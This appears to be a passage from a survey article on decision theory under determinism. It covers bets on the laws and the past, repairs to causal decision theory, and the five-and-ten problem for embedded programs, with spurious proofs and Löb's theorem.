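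Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and suppose the agent's credence in D is above one half. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she now raises her hand. She is certain that she has no causal influence on D or on the remote past. The proof uses three assumptions:

- Bet: If she cares only about answering correctly, and raising her hand affirms D while not raising it denies D, she should raise it.
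- Two-box: If she instead gains a large amount M when H is true, and a small amount T for not raising her hand, she should not raise it.
- Suppositional: Some suppositional theory gives the right advice in every case of both kinds.

Bet and Two-box each include the claim that such cases are possible. Two-box relies on the same reasoning as the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent cannot influence H, and whether H is true or false, she gets an extra T by not raising her hand.

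There are four combinations of H and D. If D is true, she raises her hand exactly when H is true, so two of the suppositional probabilities must be zero. Let letters stand for the others:

| Supposition | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| She does not | 0 | d | e | f |

Her probability of answering correctly is a if she raises her hand and d + f if she does not. Bet therefore requires

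a > d + f

and since f cannot be negative, a must be greater than d.

In the other case, raising her hand has an expected value of M(a + b), and not raising it has one of Md + T. Two-box requires

M(a + b) < Md + T

and so a + b − d < T/M. This has to hold however small T is compared with M, so a + b cannot be greater than d. Since b cannot be negative, a cannot be greater than d either. This contradicts what Bet requires, so the three assumptions cannot all be true.

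The proof requires the same credences and the same rule of supposition in both cases. EDT satisfies Bet and violates Two-box. For example, if the agent's credence in D is 0.9 whichever act she learns she has done, then a and e are both 0.9, and d is at most 0.1. With small miracles, H is equally probable on either supposition, so a + b equals d. This satisfies Two-box and violates Bet.

Elga also asks what would happen if the agent held both the past and the laws fixed, as causal decision theorists would like her to. H would then have the same probability on either supposition, so a + b = d. So would D, so a = e, and both would equal her credence in D. The second row of the table has to add up to 1, which gives

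d + e + f = (a + b) + a + f = 1

and a can be at most one half. But her credence in D is above one half, so no rule of supposition can hold both fixed.

Elga finds each of the three assumptions attractive and thinks there are workable ways to reject each one, all with drawbacks. An evidential decision theorist will readily reject Two-box. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, questions whether the agent has to apply causal suppositions to the same credences in both cases.

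### Good choices and effective ones

These cases do not show that a determined agent has no effective strategies. Ahmed and his opponents agree that Suzie's hand does not move any particles in the remote past. If Ahmed is right that she should take Bet 2 even when her hand has no influence on what she is paid, then an act can be the best choice without being an effective means to what the agent wants. That would refute CDT, but stopping smoking could still lengthen the smoker's life.

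The scientist's case has more to do with effectiveness. If L is true, affirming it is an effective way for her to tell the truth and denying it is not. But on Lewis's theory, if she affirms L, she would also have told the truth by denying it, so his counterfactuals don't distinguish the effective act from the ineffective one. This is a good reason to doubt that we can always use small miracles to work out what an act would achieve, but we can recognise the failure only because we already know which of her two acts would work.

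## Attempts to repair causal decision theory

Suzie knows that she cannot lawfully win the $10, and the scientist knows that her answer will not affect the laws. Under standard CDT, neither can use this knowledge, and most attempts to repair the theory look for a way to let them. A repair should also still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since agreeing with that advice is the usual reason for accepting CDT.

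### Dropping outcomes that would break a law

Sandgren and Williamson describe Simone, who is convinced that her universe is deterministic. Someone offers her a bet on H, a proposition about the past that she is 99% sure is true. She also knows that H and the laws together determine that she will not bet.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | wins a car worth $10,000 | loses $10 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

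Her choice has no influence on the past, so under CDT she gives H a weight of 0.99 when she considers betting:

U(bet) = 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9,899.90

Refusing is worth nothing, so she should bet. But the laws do not allow her to win the car. If she bets, H is false and she loses $10.

On Sandgren and Williamson's selective theory, she evaluates each act in three steps:

1. She strikes out every state in which she knows that the act would violate a law.
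2. She divides all her credence among the remaining states, in the same proportions as before.
3. She calculates the act's expected utility with the new credences.

In symbols, the value of an act A is

U_R(A) = Σ C(K | not D_A) · u(o(A, K)), summed over the dependency hypotheses K,

where D_A is the proposition that one of the states she struck out for A obtains. When Simone considers betting, she strikes out H. Only the state in which H is false remains, so betting is worth −$10 and she should refuse. When Suzie considers Bet 1, she strikes out the state in which P is true, and when she considers Bet 2, she strikes out the state in which P is false. Bet 1 is then worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1.

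Simone would win a car if she bet and H were true, but Sandgren and Williamson deny that this gives her a reason to bet, because she knows she could win only if the laws were different. They call it wishful to bet in the hope of such an outcome. They take no position on whether she is able to bet, since their advice is the same either way.

People who believe in determinism think that all but one of their acts would violate the laws, but they usually don't know which ones. They can't strike out any outcomes, so their calculations are the same as under CDT. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, for example, a 99% reliable predictor can be wrong without violating a law, so all four outcomes stay in the table and the agent should take both boxes.

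The selective theory gives Suzie's two bets exactly the values that EDT does, but Sandgren and Williamson deny that the theories are the same. They say that Simone strikes out the car because of what she believes the laws allow, not because betting would be bad news about H. The ordinary Newcomb problem supports them, since they recommend taking both boxes there even though doing so is bad news.

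### A predictor who reads the brain

The selective theory does not recommend two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. For example, suppose the predictor scanned the agent yesterday and recorded the exact physical state that, by the laws of nature, leads to her choice today. He filled the opaque box if that state leads to one-boxing. The scanner never makes a mistake, and she knows all this.

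If the box is full, the agent could take both boxes only by violating a law of nature, so she rules out the possibility that it is full when she considers two-boxing. For the same reason, she rules out the possibility that it is empty when she considers one-boxing. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. On the selective theory she should therefore take one box, even though her choice doesn't affect what is in it and she would get an extra $1,000 by taking both.

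In the gene story set in the world with two possible pasts, the gene takes the place of the scanner. Suppose the smoker knows that, by a law of nature, she will stop smoking if and only if she has the gene for a long life. If a long life is worth 100 to her and the pleasure of smoking is worth 5, then on the selective theory stopping is worth 100 and going on is worth 5. On this theory she should stop, although stopping does not lengthen her life. So the theory does not always favour the act that is an effective means to what the agent wants.

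Sandgren and Williamson could accept one-boxing in the scanner case. Kment notes that even people who normally take both boxes may be tempted to take one if they are certain the prediction is correct. Consistency is another reason to accept it. Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, and two-boxing is $1,000 better than one-boxing whether or not the box is full. In both cases, the laws exclude two of the four outcomes in the table. Anyone who recommends Bet 2 to Suzie and two boxes to the agent with the scanner has to find a relevant difference between the cases, and the difference in the amounts of money is not relevant.

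A less perfect scanner makes more trouble. If it misreads one brain in a hundred, a person can lawfully take both boxes and find the million. The agent no longer has anything to strike out, so she should take both. A similar problem arises if Suzie is only 99% sure that P determines what she will do. Sandgren and Williamson consider three standards for striking out an outcome:

- The agent must be certain that it would violate a law. With 99% confidence, Suzie should then take Bet 1.
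- She must be confident enough that it would. If 99% is enough, she should take Bet 2.
- She must know that it would. The answer then depends on how she came by her belief.

They don't choose among these. Under the first standard, a very small doubt matters a great deal. They defend this by saying that losing certainty can turn an impossible outcome into a possible one. The second standard needs a cut-off, which they suggest may be vague.

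Ahmed has a related objection. We can describe any Newcomb problem as a lottery between a predictor who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. If the agent ruled out the impossible outcomes in each case, the selective theory would recommend one-boxing in every Newcomb problem. Sandgren and Williamson reply that "the predictor is right" is not a dependency hypothesis, so it can't be used as a state in the calculation. This seems correct, because whether the predictor is right depends partly on what the agent does.

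### Keeping both the past and the laws

Williamson and Sandgren acknowledge that the selective theory does not help the scientist. She has no idea whether L leads her to affirm it or to deny it, so she does not know of any outcome that would violate a law. Her problem is that, on Lewis's theory, L would have been false if she had answered differently. Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways to keep L fixed, so that she can use L and its negation as her dependency hypotheses, and she should then affirm L.

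The first repair, taken from Daniel Nolan, adds impossible worlds to Lewis's theory. Suppose that the past and L together entail that she affirms L. Then there is an impossible world with the same past in which L is true without exception and she still denies it. If this is the closest world in which she denies L, her denial would have been wrong, as we would expect.

Williamson and Sandgren count a world as less similar to ours the more impossible events it contains. Otherwise the closest impossible world might be one in which she both denies L and affirms it. She would be right to affirm L in that world, so denying it would seem to do her no harm. Williamson and Sandgren also have to say how much an impossible outcome is worth, a difficulty Schwarz had raised for a similar proposal of his own.

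This approach also avoids Elga's proof. He assigns zero probability to combinations that no possible world contains, such as the agent not raising her hand when the past and the laws entail that she does. If impossible worlds are included, this combination can have a positive probability, and the agent can hold both the past and the laws fixed.

The second way uses only possible worlds. When scientists argue about the laws, they presumably want to know which laws hold in this world, not which would have held if they had acted differently. If the scientist is betting on whether this world obeys L, a different answer would not have changed what she was betting on, and "This world obeys L" would still have been true.

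A critic can insist that the bet concerns whichever world would have resulted from her choice. Williamson and Sandgren reply that she then faces no genuine decision, because her act would affect which dependency hypothesis is true, and "you can't make a difference to how you can make a difference." They suggest that we think she should affirm L because we confuse this strange bet with an ordinary one. This keeps CDT from giving bad advice about the strange bet, but only because CDT then gives no advice about it.

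If we hold both the past and the laws fixed, the agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes, even if the predictor used a perfect scanner. But then Suzie should also take Bet 1, since P stays the same whichever bet she takes. The problem is even clearer in another of their examples, a bet that costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays you $100 if you actually don't. If you are 90% sure that you will turn it down, taking it seems to be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = $89, although nobody could win by taking it.

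Williamson and Sandgren therefore recommend combining their two repairs. The agent holds the past and the laws fixed, and also excludes whatever she knows to be unlawful. The scientist then affirms L, and Suzie takes Bet 2. If a physicist convinces the scientist that L determines that she will not affirm it, she should deny L, because she can no longer lawfully affirm it and be right. The agent with the scanner again takes one box.

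### Assuming that the act is possible

Kment objects that this combination needs two unrelated changes to solve two similar problems. He also describes a bet that it gets wrong. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state and the actual laws determine that the agent keeps her arm down. She is certain of determinism. Yesterday someone tossed a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, and the result has nothing to do with what she does today. If she raises her arm, she wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she keeps it down, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails.

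If she raises her arm, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads. If she keeps it down, P is true, and she wins if it landed tails. Keeping it down gives her a 60% chance of a dollar, compared with 40% for raising it. But if her credence in P is one half before she decides, then under CDT raising her arm is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 and keeping it down is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Kment argues that the selective theory also favours raising her arm, because she could lawfully win or lose with either act and so has no outcome to strike out.

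His own theory starts from the principle that an agent should hold fixed whatever her decision does not causally affect. These unaffected facts include the laws and, unless there is backward causation, the past. If an act is compatible with them, its value is the value of the outcome that they and the act together entail. If it is incompatible with them, Kment thinks it has no such value, and he does not look for a substitute in the closest world where the agent does it. She should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the unaffected facts:

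U(A) = Σ C(B | A is compatible with the unaffected facts) · v(o(A, B)),

where each B is a complete hypothesis about the unaffected facts.

Suzie must assume that P is false when she evaluates Bet 1 and true when she evaluates Bet 2, so she should take Bet 2. For the scientist, we can use the earlier figures and suppose that the laws leave her answer open if L is false. Affirming L is compatible with the unaffected facts if L is true and leads her to affirm it (credence 0.495) or if L is false (credence 0.01). The value of affirming is therefore 0.495/0.505, or about 0.98, and the value of denying is 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02.

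Kment accepts that a scientist should sometimes deny a law she believes. Suppose she is 60% sure that L is true and determines that she will deny it, 10% sure that L is true and determines that she will affirm it, and 30% sure that L is false and her answer is open. To evaluate affirming, she must set aside the first possibility, so affirming is worth 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. To evaluate denying, she must set aside the second, so denying is worth 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. She should therefore deny L, although she is 70% confident of it. This advice is odd but not absurd, because if L is true, it probably prevents her from affirming it.

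In Newcomb's problem, Kment's advice depends on whether the agent thinks that the unaffected facts determine her choice. If she is certain that they don't, his theory agrees with CDT and she should take both boxes. If she is certain that they do, it agrees with EDT and she should take one, even if the predictor is only 99% reliable. Otherwise, each act's value is a weighted average of its values in the two cases.

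Kment does not say how confident in determinism the agent has to be before she should take one box. Suppose that she is equally likely to take one box or two, that the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and that the predictor is 99% reliable, whether or not the unaffected facts determine her choice. Let q be her credence that they do. When she assumes that an act is compatible with the unaffected facts, the credence that they determine her choice becomes w = q/(2 − q), so

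U(one-box) = 990,000w + 500,000(1 − w)

U(two-box) = 11,000w + 501,000(1 − w)

One-boxing is better when w exceeds 1/980, that is, when q exceeds about 0.2%. With q at 1%, one-boxing is worth about $502,500 and two-boxing about $498,500. Since it is still an open question whether our world is deterministic, almost everyone should give determinism at least that much credence. The theory therefore recommends two-boxing only to people who are nearly certain that their choices are not determined.

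Kment's theory is even less help to the smoker. It implies that if she is certain of determinism, she should follow EDT in everything she does. So in the original version of Fisher's problem, she should stop smoking even though she is sure that stopping doesn't lengthen her life. The worry about determinism and effective strategies arises for people like her, and for them the theory does not separate effective strategies from mere correlations.

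Kment also considers what happens as an agent becomes more confident that her choice is determined. If she is certain that past facts give her choice a 99.99% chance without determining it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Once she becomes certain that they determine it, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000. He replies that this jump should not surprise us, because each act's value depends on what she believes on the assumption that the act is possible, and these beliefs also change suddenly. This explains where the jump comes from, but it won't reassure anyone who finds the jump itself implausible.

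### Letting context decide what stays fixed

In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara keeps the idea that an agent should choose an act that would have a good outcome. He thinks CDT goes wrong because it treats counterfactuals as less sensitive to context than they are. Suppose you turn down a bet on heads while a coin is in the air, and the coin lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had accepted, even if the toss was a matter of chance. But it does not seem true that you would have won if I had tossed a different coin. We hold the result fixed in the first case because your decision had no influence on it.

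On McNamara's theory, a context makes certain questions salient, and we hold their answers fixed when we consider what would have happened. In a decision, these questions are roughly about the background facts that, together with each act, cause the outcomes the agent cares about. The answers must not depend causally on what she does, and each answer must be compatible with each of her options. If a man threatens to smash your windscreen unless you pay him, for example, you cannot hold fixed whether it will be smashed, because that depends on whether you pay.

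The scientist's question is whether L is true. If we hold the answer fixed, she would be right to affirm L exactly when L is true, so she should affirm it. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box. If we hold that answer fixed, the agent should take both boxes.

For Suzie, the question cannot be whether P is true, because each answer rules out one of the bets. That leaves only a trivial question, whose single answer is true in every case she considers possible. Nothing specific is then held fixed, and in such contexts McNamara's theory agrees with EDT. Suzie's credence that she would win if she took a bet equals her credence that she wins given that she takes it, so she should take Bet 2.

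A more complicated version replaces P with H, a detailed description of the remote past. The agent is almost certain of deterministic laws L under which H leads to Bet 2 and its negation leads to Bet 1. If she asks whether H is true, Bet 1 is $9 better whatever the answer. If she asks instead whether L is true, she is almost certain that it is, and in that case Bet 2 wins a dollar and Bet 1 loses one. She can't hold both answers fixed, because H and L together rule out Bet 1. McNamara thinks both questions are salient and we should combine them into the most detailed question that an answer to either one would settle. In this case that is the trivial question, so the agent should again take Bet 2.

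McNamara uses this difference to answer Elga, who thinks that anyone sympathetic to CDT is under pressure to take the equivalent of Bet 1, because the usual argument for two-boxing applies just as well to bets on the past. McNamara replies that two-boxing is better on every acceptable reading of the counterfactuals in Newcomb's problem, while the equivalent of Bet 1 is better on only some acceptable readings.

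The scanner case weakens this reply. If the agent is certain that the prediction is correct, a full box is incompatible with two-boxing, so she can't hold the contents of the box fixed. By McNamara's rule, only the trivial question remains, and she should take one box. If she is only almost certain, because she slightly doubts the laws that make the scanner work, she faces two competing questions, as in the bet on H. So his theory stops recommending two-boxing in the same case as the selective theory.

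His treatment of competing questions also depends heavily on his view that Bet 2 is clearly right. He has some sympathy with the view that CDT gives no single answer when two questions compete, but rejects it because the intuition about the bet is so strong. Someone without that intuition, such as Schwarz, would have little reason to combine the questions. Because the agent must already know what depends causally on her act, the theory can't also explain what makes a strategy effective.

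### Following counterfactuals instead of causes

Brian Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) proposes judging an act by what would be the case if the agent did it, whether or not the act would cause it. Philosophers have usually treated this as a version of CDT, but the two give different verdicts in an example from Kment. You and Mary each have a button. The first press of either button will make the world better tomorrow, and any later press will do nothing. Mary is certain to press hers just after yours disappears this evening. If you press your button, you will cause the improvement, but the world would have improved anyway. If you don't care who causes it, you have no reason to press. Hedden's rule gives this result, but under a rule of choosing the act with the best effects, you should press.

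According to McNamara, Hedden discusses a case with the same payoffs as Suzie's, in which she bets on the proposition that the past and the laws, whatever they are, determine that she takes Bet 2. Hedden thinks CDT recommends Bet 1, since she cannot cause the past or the laws to be different. But if determinism is true, the past or the laws would have been different if she had bet differently. If she took Bet 1, the proposition would be false and she would lose a dollar, so on Hedden's rule she should take Bet 2. McNamara doubts that CDT recommends Bet 1 in this case and thinks some versions may recommend neither bet.

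If counterfactuals allow small miracles, Hedden's rule also recommends taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, even with the scanner, because the contents of the opaque box would have been the same whatever she did. The rule can treat the scanner differently from his bet because the truth of the proposition in the bet would vary with her act. But the quality of its advice depends on the counterfactuals it uses. If they allow small miracles, the scientist should still deny the law she believes. If they instead allow slightly different pasts, as Dorr proposes, she should affirm it, but an agent with good evidence for a description of the early universe may then have to deny that description. Hedden's rule explains why counterfactuals matter more than causes in some decisions, but it doesn't settle which counterfactuals to use.

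### Leaving the formula alone

Fusco keeps CDT's formula and looks at the credences an agent puts into it. She treats the laws as a kind of predictor. Someone who leans towards two-boxing becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw it and left the box empty. Similarly, someone who leans towards raising her hand becomes more confident that the past and the laws lead to it. The agent's credences may therefore change differently in Elga's two cases, which his proof does not allow. Fusco aims to let a causal decision theorist affirm the laws she believes and still take both boxes.

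As Simone leans towards betting, H becomes less probable and betting looks worse. Leaning towards refusing has the opposite effect. The two acts are equally good when her credence in H is 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. On a version of CDT that James Joyce has defended, she should keep revising her credences until she reaches this point, where she is indifferent between betting and refusing. Sandgren and Williamson object that she should not be indifferent, because betting can only lose her $10.

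They describe a worse case with three acts. The first pays $100 in one state and nothing in two others, but the laws exclude it in the state where it pays. Each of the other two pays $10 whenever the laws allow it. An agent who starts with equal credences and uses Joyce's method ends up almost 90% inclined towards the first act, which can never pay anything.

Changes in credence alone cannot help Suzie either, because Bet 1 is $9 better whatever her credence in P. So Fusco's reply is best understood as an answer to Elga's proof, not to every bet on the past.

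Another way to keep CDT is to deny that these agents face a real decision. Joyce argues that if each state in an agent's decision problem entails a single act, she is trying to find out what she will do, not choosing it. He doesn't think this is true of all determined agents, since someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can use states such as "rain" and "no rain" that leave her act open. Toby Solomon goes further and holds that agents must reject the possibility of determinism while they deliberate.

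Sandgren and Williamson reply with an example of two people who face the same bets. Both think the laws determine what they will do. Barbara is almost certain that the world is in a state where the first bet would lose her $100, while Ian is almost certain that it is in a state where the first bet would win him $200. Barbara should avoid the first bet and Ian should take it. If neither of them faced a decision, we could not give them this advice.

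Kment makes a similar objection to Joyce's suggestion that, in a related bet, the agent should consider only the possibility that her act is undetermined. Suppose you are highly confident that determinism is true. A bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A bet against determinism pays $1 if it is false and loses $1,000,000 if it is true. If you considered only the possibility that determinism is false, you would bet against it to win $1, despite being highly confident that you would lose $1,000,000.

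Some causal decision theorists would accept the theory's advice that Suzie should take Bet 1 and Simone should bet. Sandgren and Williamson find this counterintuitive, and ask how Simone could have a good reason to do something that would succeed only if a law failed. They add that if the defenders of unrevised CDT are right, decision theory at least does not conflict with determinism.

The scanner and the gene story give these defenders a better case than Sandgren and Williamson allow. Under unrevised CDT, the agent takes both boxes however the predictor learned what she would do, and the smoker who knows that stopping will not lengthen her life keeps smoking for pleasure. We would expect these results if an agent should always choose the more effective means. People who accept them but find Bet 1 absurd have to explain why they treat such similar cases differently.

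Simone's bet is harder to defend than Suzie's. Whether or not P is true, Suzie would have done worse with Bet 2. But if Simone bets, H is false, and she would have done better to refuse. If she refuses, she will probably think that H is true and that she would have won a car by betting. The comparison with two-boxing therefore supports Bet 1 but does not show that Simone should bet.

| Repair | Changed rule | Bets on the past or the laws | Newcomb's problem | Main cost |
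|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective theory | Strike out outcomes known to violate a law, then renormalise | Simone refuses and Suzie takes Bet 2, but the scientist still denies L | Two boxes, but one with a perfect scanner | A tiny doubt can reverse the advice |
| Law-abiding theory | Hold both the past and the laws fixed | The scientist affirms L, but Suzie takes Bet 1 unless we add the selective theory | Two boxes, if used alone | Needs impossible worlds, or gives no advice about some bets |
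| Contextualist theory | Hold fixed the answers to the salient questions | The scientist affirms L and Suzie takes Bet 2 | Two boxes, but one with a perfect scanner | Depends on which questions are salient and how they combine |
| Assuming the act is possible | Judge each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts it does not affect | Suzie takes Bet 2, and the scientist usually affirms L | One box, unless the agent is nearly certain that her choice is undetermined | Same advice as EDT for convinced determinists |
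| Shifting credences | Keep the formula, but let credences change during deliberation | Aims to let the agent affirm the laws in Elga's case, but does not help Suzie | Two boxes | Deliberation may end in indifference or favour a useless act |
| Counterfactual theory | Judge an act by what would be so if the agent did it, whether or not the act causes it | Bet 2 in Hedden's version; other bets depend on the theory of counterfactuals | Two boxes, with small miracles | Still needs the right counterfactuals |
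| Unrevised CDT | None | Simone bets, Suzie takes Bet 1 and the scientist denies L | Two boxes | Recommends bets that the agent knows she cannot lawfully win |

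## Programs that reason about their own output

Simone knows that the laws of nature rule out her betting and winning the car, but she does both in some possible worlds with other laws. A computer program that works out what its own code will do has no such alternative, because its output for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the fact that 91 is 7 times 13. If the code returns 5 for that input, it does not return 10 in any possible world, whatever the past or the laws of nature there.

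Several earlier replies to determinism fail here. Lewis's and Dorr's accounts both need a possible world in which this code returns 10, and there is none. Gallow requires every combination of values in a model to be possible, so his models cannot include that output either. On the selective theory, the program would rule out every state when it considered returning 10, leaving none to assign credence to. The program needs a logical counterfactual, one whose antecedent is logically impossible.

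### Agents outside and inside their worlds

Standard models of choice avoid this problem by putting the agent outside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function that turns button presses into pictures on a screen. If f(a) is the score from a sequence of presses a, Alexei should choose the a with the highest f(a). He can try any input, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

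Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal learning agent, has the same design. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so AIXI is not part of any environment it considers.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, an embedded agent who is part of the environment she reasons about. Her action is one more fact about that environment. She isn't given a function f that takes her action as an input, and only one action will ever occur.

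Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that the standard model is accurate for a chess-playing program. But it is inaccurate when the environment contains copies of the program, or a predictor who has read its code. The smoker is also part of her environment, but she has no complete description of herself. A program can have its own source code and the code of its environment, and can try to prove theorems about both.

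### The five-and-ten problem

In Demski and Garrabrant's main example, a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and only the money matters. The environment's code pays 5 if the program returns 5 and 10 if it returns 10. The program works as follows:

1. For a long time, search for a proof of some statement of the form "if I return 5, the payout is x, and if I return 10, the payout is y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
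2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

If the program searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although we would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

Two facts about logic explain this. The first is that "if A then B" in these proofs means only that A is not true without B. Such a conditional is true whenever A is false, whatever B says. The second is Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, can prove about its own proofs. In words, if the system can prove that a proof of P would imply the truth of P, then it can prove P. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

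□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can prove □P → P only for statements P that it can also prove outright. It therefore can't prove □P → P for every P, even though we might expect it to, since a proof ought to guarantee truth.

Now let P be the statement "if the program returns 5, the payout is 5, and if the program returns 10, the payout is 0". The system can reason about the code like this:

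1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the program, given enough time, finds a proof that five pays more than ten.
3. So the program returns 5.
4. The payout is then 5, which makes the first half of P true.
5. The program does not return 10, so the second half of P has a false antecedent and is true as well.
6. So if P is provable, P is true.
7. Lines 1 to 6 are a proof of □P → P. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

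The program therefore finds a proof that it would get nothing by taking the ten, and takes the five. The statement is true only because the program never takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The mistake is in the program's design, which treats a conditional with a false antecedent as information about what an act would achieve, so the program could not discover a mistake in the proof by thinking longer.

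### How much depends on the design

This program is slightly rigged, since it takes the $5 when it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a program that accepts the first proof it finds about what both acts pay, then takes whichever act pays more according to that proof. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the payouts are easy to read off the environment's code. But if we rewrite that code to compute the same payouts in a more complicated way, the shortest proof may be spurious.

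Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly when a related program goes wrong. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which these programs were meant to implement.) His program searches for the value of each act separately, testing possible values in a fixed order. To reach the bad conclusion, it must be able to prove that it would find "ten pays 0" before any other value for ten. If it could reach that conclusion without being able to prove this, it could prove in the same way that it takes the ten, and the system would be inconsistent.

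Benson-Tilsen proves that the program's choice depends only on the true payouts and on the first value it tests for each act. If the program breaks ties in favor of the $10, his result implies that it takes the $5 exactly when the first value it tests for the $10 is below 5 and below the first value it tests for the $5. For example, it takes the $5 if it first tests 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10, but takes the $10 if it first tests 10 for both. The order in which a program looks for proofs is unrelated to which bill is worth more, so its success here is partly luck.

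Someone else can also exploit the weakness. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, and describes an agent that accepts proofs from outside, checks them, and does whatever act a valid proof favours. A malicious helper can choose a spurious proof that becomes valid because the agent acts on it, so checking the proof does not protect the agent.

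People have no such trouble choosing between $5 and $10. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this belief does no harm because she still takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant think the example shows that we do not understand how people compare acts, since a straightforward attempt to write down the process fails even when everything about the world is known. They are not predicting that future machines will fail at this particular choice.

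### Being unsure of one's own act

It might seem enough for the program to be slightly uncertain about what it will do. Without any such uncertainty, an agent that uses conditional probabilities has a problem even if it never searches for proofs. An ideal Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth. If it knows its code and the code returns 5, it gives probability 0 to taking the ten, so probabilities conditional on taking the ten are undefined. Pruss's adviser had the same problem, but he had to know the past and the laws to have it.

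A real program may be unsure what it will output, because it does not know every logical truth and can know its code without knowing whether its hardware will run the code correctly. But a small doubt may not rule out the spurious proof. Demski and Garrabrant note that a program only 95% sure that it is in a five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the case it considers likely.

A program's doubt about its own output can also make the conditional probabilities defined but misleading. In their example, a program is confident that it will go left at a fork, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, but a damaged machine that goes right will then do things worth −100. Conditional on going right, the program expects 10 − 100 = −90, so it goes left. It avoids the better path because it already believes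 that it would take that path only if damaged.

A causal decision theorist would say that the program should set its path to "right" and leave its circuits as they are, because the damage would cause the right turn, not the reverse. The right path is then worth 10. This answer is correct, but it requires a causal model in which the path and the circuits are separate variables. A program that has only a probability distribution, or only source code, would still need to obtain such a model.

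### Beliefs about one's own future acts

Everitt and his colleagues give their agent both the doubt and the causal model. In their physicalistic model, the environment has a hidden state s, which can influence the agent's action a as well as what the agent then perceives, e. For a single decision, the probabilities are

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a).

The middle factor is the agent's belief about how likely it is to do a if the hidden state is s. EDT weights the hidden states by P(s | a), and CDT weights them by P(s).

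An agent with several decisions to make can also treat its later choices as evidence. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent may later meet a kitten, and it can see a doctor first. The visit lowers the agent's utility by 4 and untreated illness lowers it by 10, so for an agent that won't pet the kitten anyway, the visit is worthwhile if the chance of having the parasite is above 40%. The agent goes to the doctor if it follows a version of EDT that counts only its next act as evidence. If it follows a version that counts its whole plan, it stays at home, because it takes the fact that it would not pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, even though it may never meet one.

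CDT has only one sequential version, because setting later acts provides no evidence about the hidden state. A causal agent can still use a forecast of its own behaviour. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, an agent that foresees it will take both boxes will pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both. The fine makes one-boxing the better act, so the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box and the agent ends up with $700,000.

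These agents can predict themselves without trouble because, in the model, they are never certain what they will do. Everitt and colleagues require every action to have a positive probability in every hidden state, because an agent cannot condition on an action with zero probability. Yet they also assume that the agent's actual policy is deterministic. They acknowledge the mismatch and defend it partly by arguing that the environment might alter the agent's algorithm before it acts. Requiring positive probabilities is reasonable for studying planning, but it rules out the five-and-ten program by assumption and does not guarantee that the probabilities given to unlikely actions are sensible, as the cosmic ray example shows.

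### Doing whatever one proves one will not do

Another approach is to make sure that the program can never prove which act it will do. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives a program three steps, using an idea that he credits to Vladimir Nesov and himself:

1. If the formal system proves that the program will not do some act, do that act at once.
2. Otherwise, for each act, find a value that the system proves will result if the program does it.
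3. Do the act with the highest value.

People call the first step "playing chicken with the universe". The program also has an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any statement is provable, so the program never has to stop a search for a proof too early.

The first step blocks the bad proof. Suppose the system proves "if the program takes the $10, the payout is 0". It can also prove from the environment's code that "if the program takes the $10, the payout is 10". The payout cannot be both, so the system proves that the program will not take the $10. But the first step then makes the program take it, so the system has proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore never proves the first statement, and the program finds the correct value for each act and takes the $10.

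The program therefore never has to act on the first step, whose presence is enough to keep certain proofs from existing. In Slepnev's words, the step puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach", although the program and its world remain fully deterministic. Anyone who trusts the system can prove from outside it that the program takes the $10, but there is no such proof within the system.

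This is a strict version of the ban on self-prediction that Price defends for people. Slepnev builds the program so that the proof is unavailable, so he does not have to argue for the ban. A commenter on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018) objected that an algorithm cannot act against its own output. Nesov answered that a program may have to consider a situation without knowing whether it is real. If the program would respond to "you will take the five" by taking the ten, it can never be given a correct forecast of that kind. The same is true of Ismael's smoker, who lights a cigarette to spite her partner's forecast.

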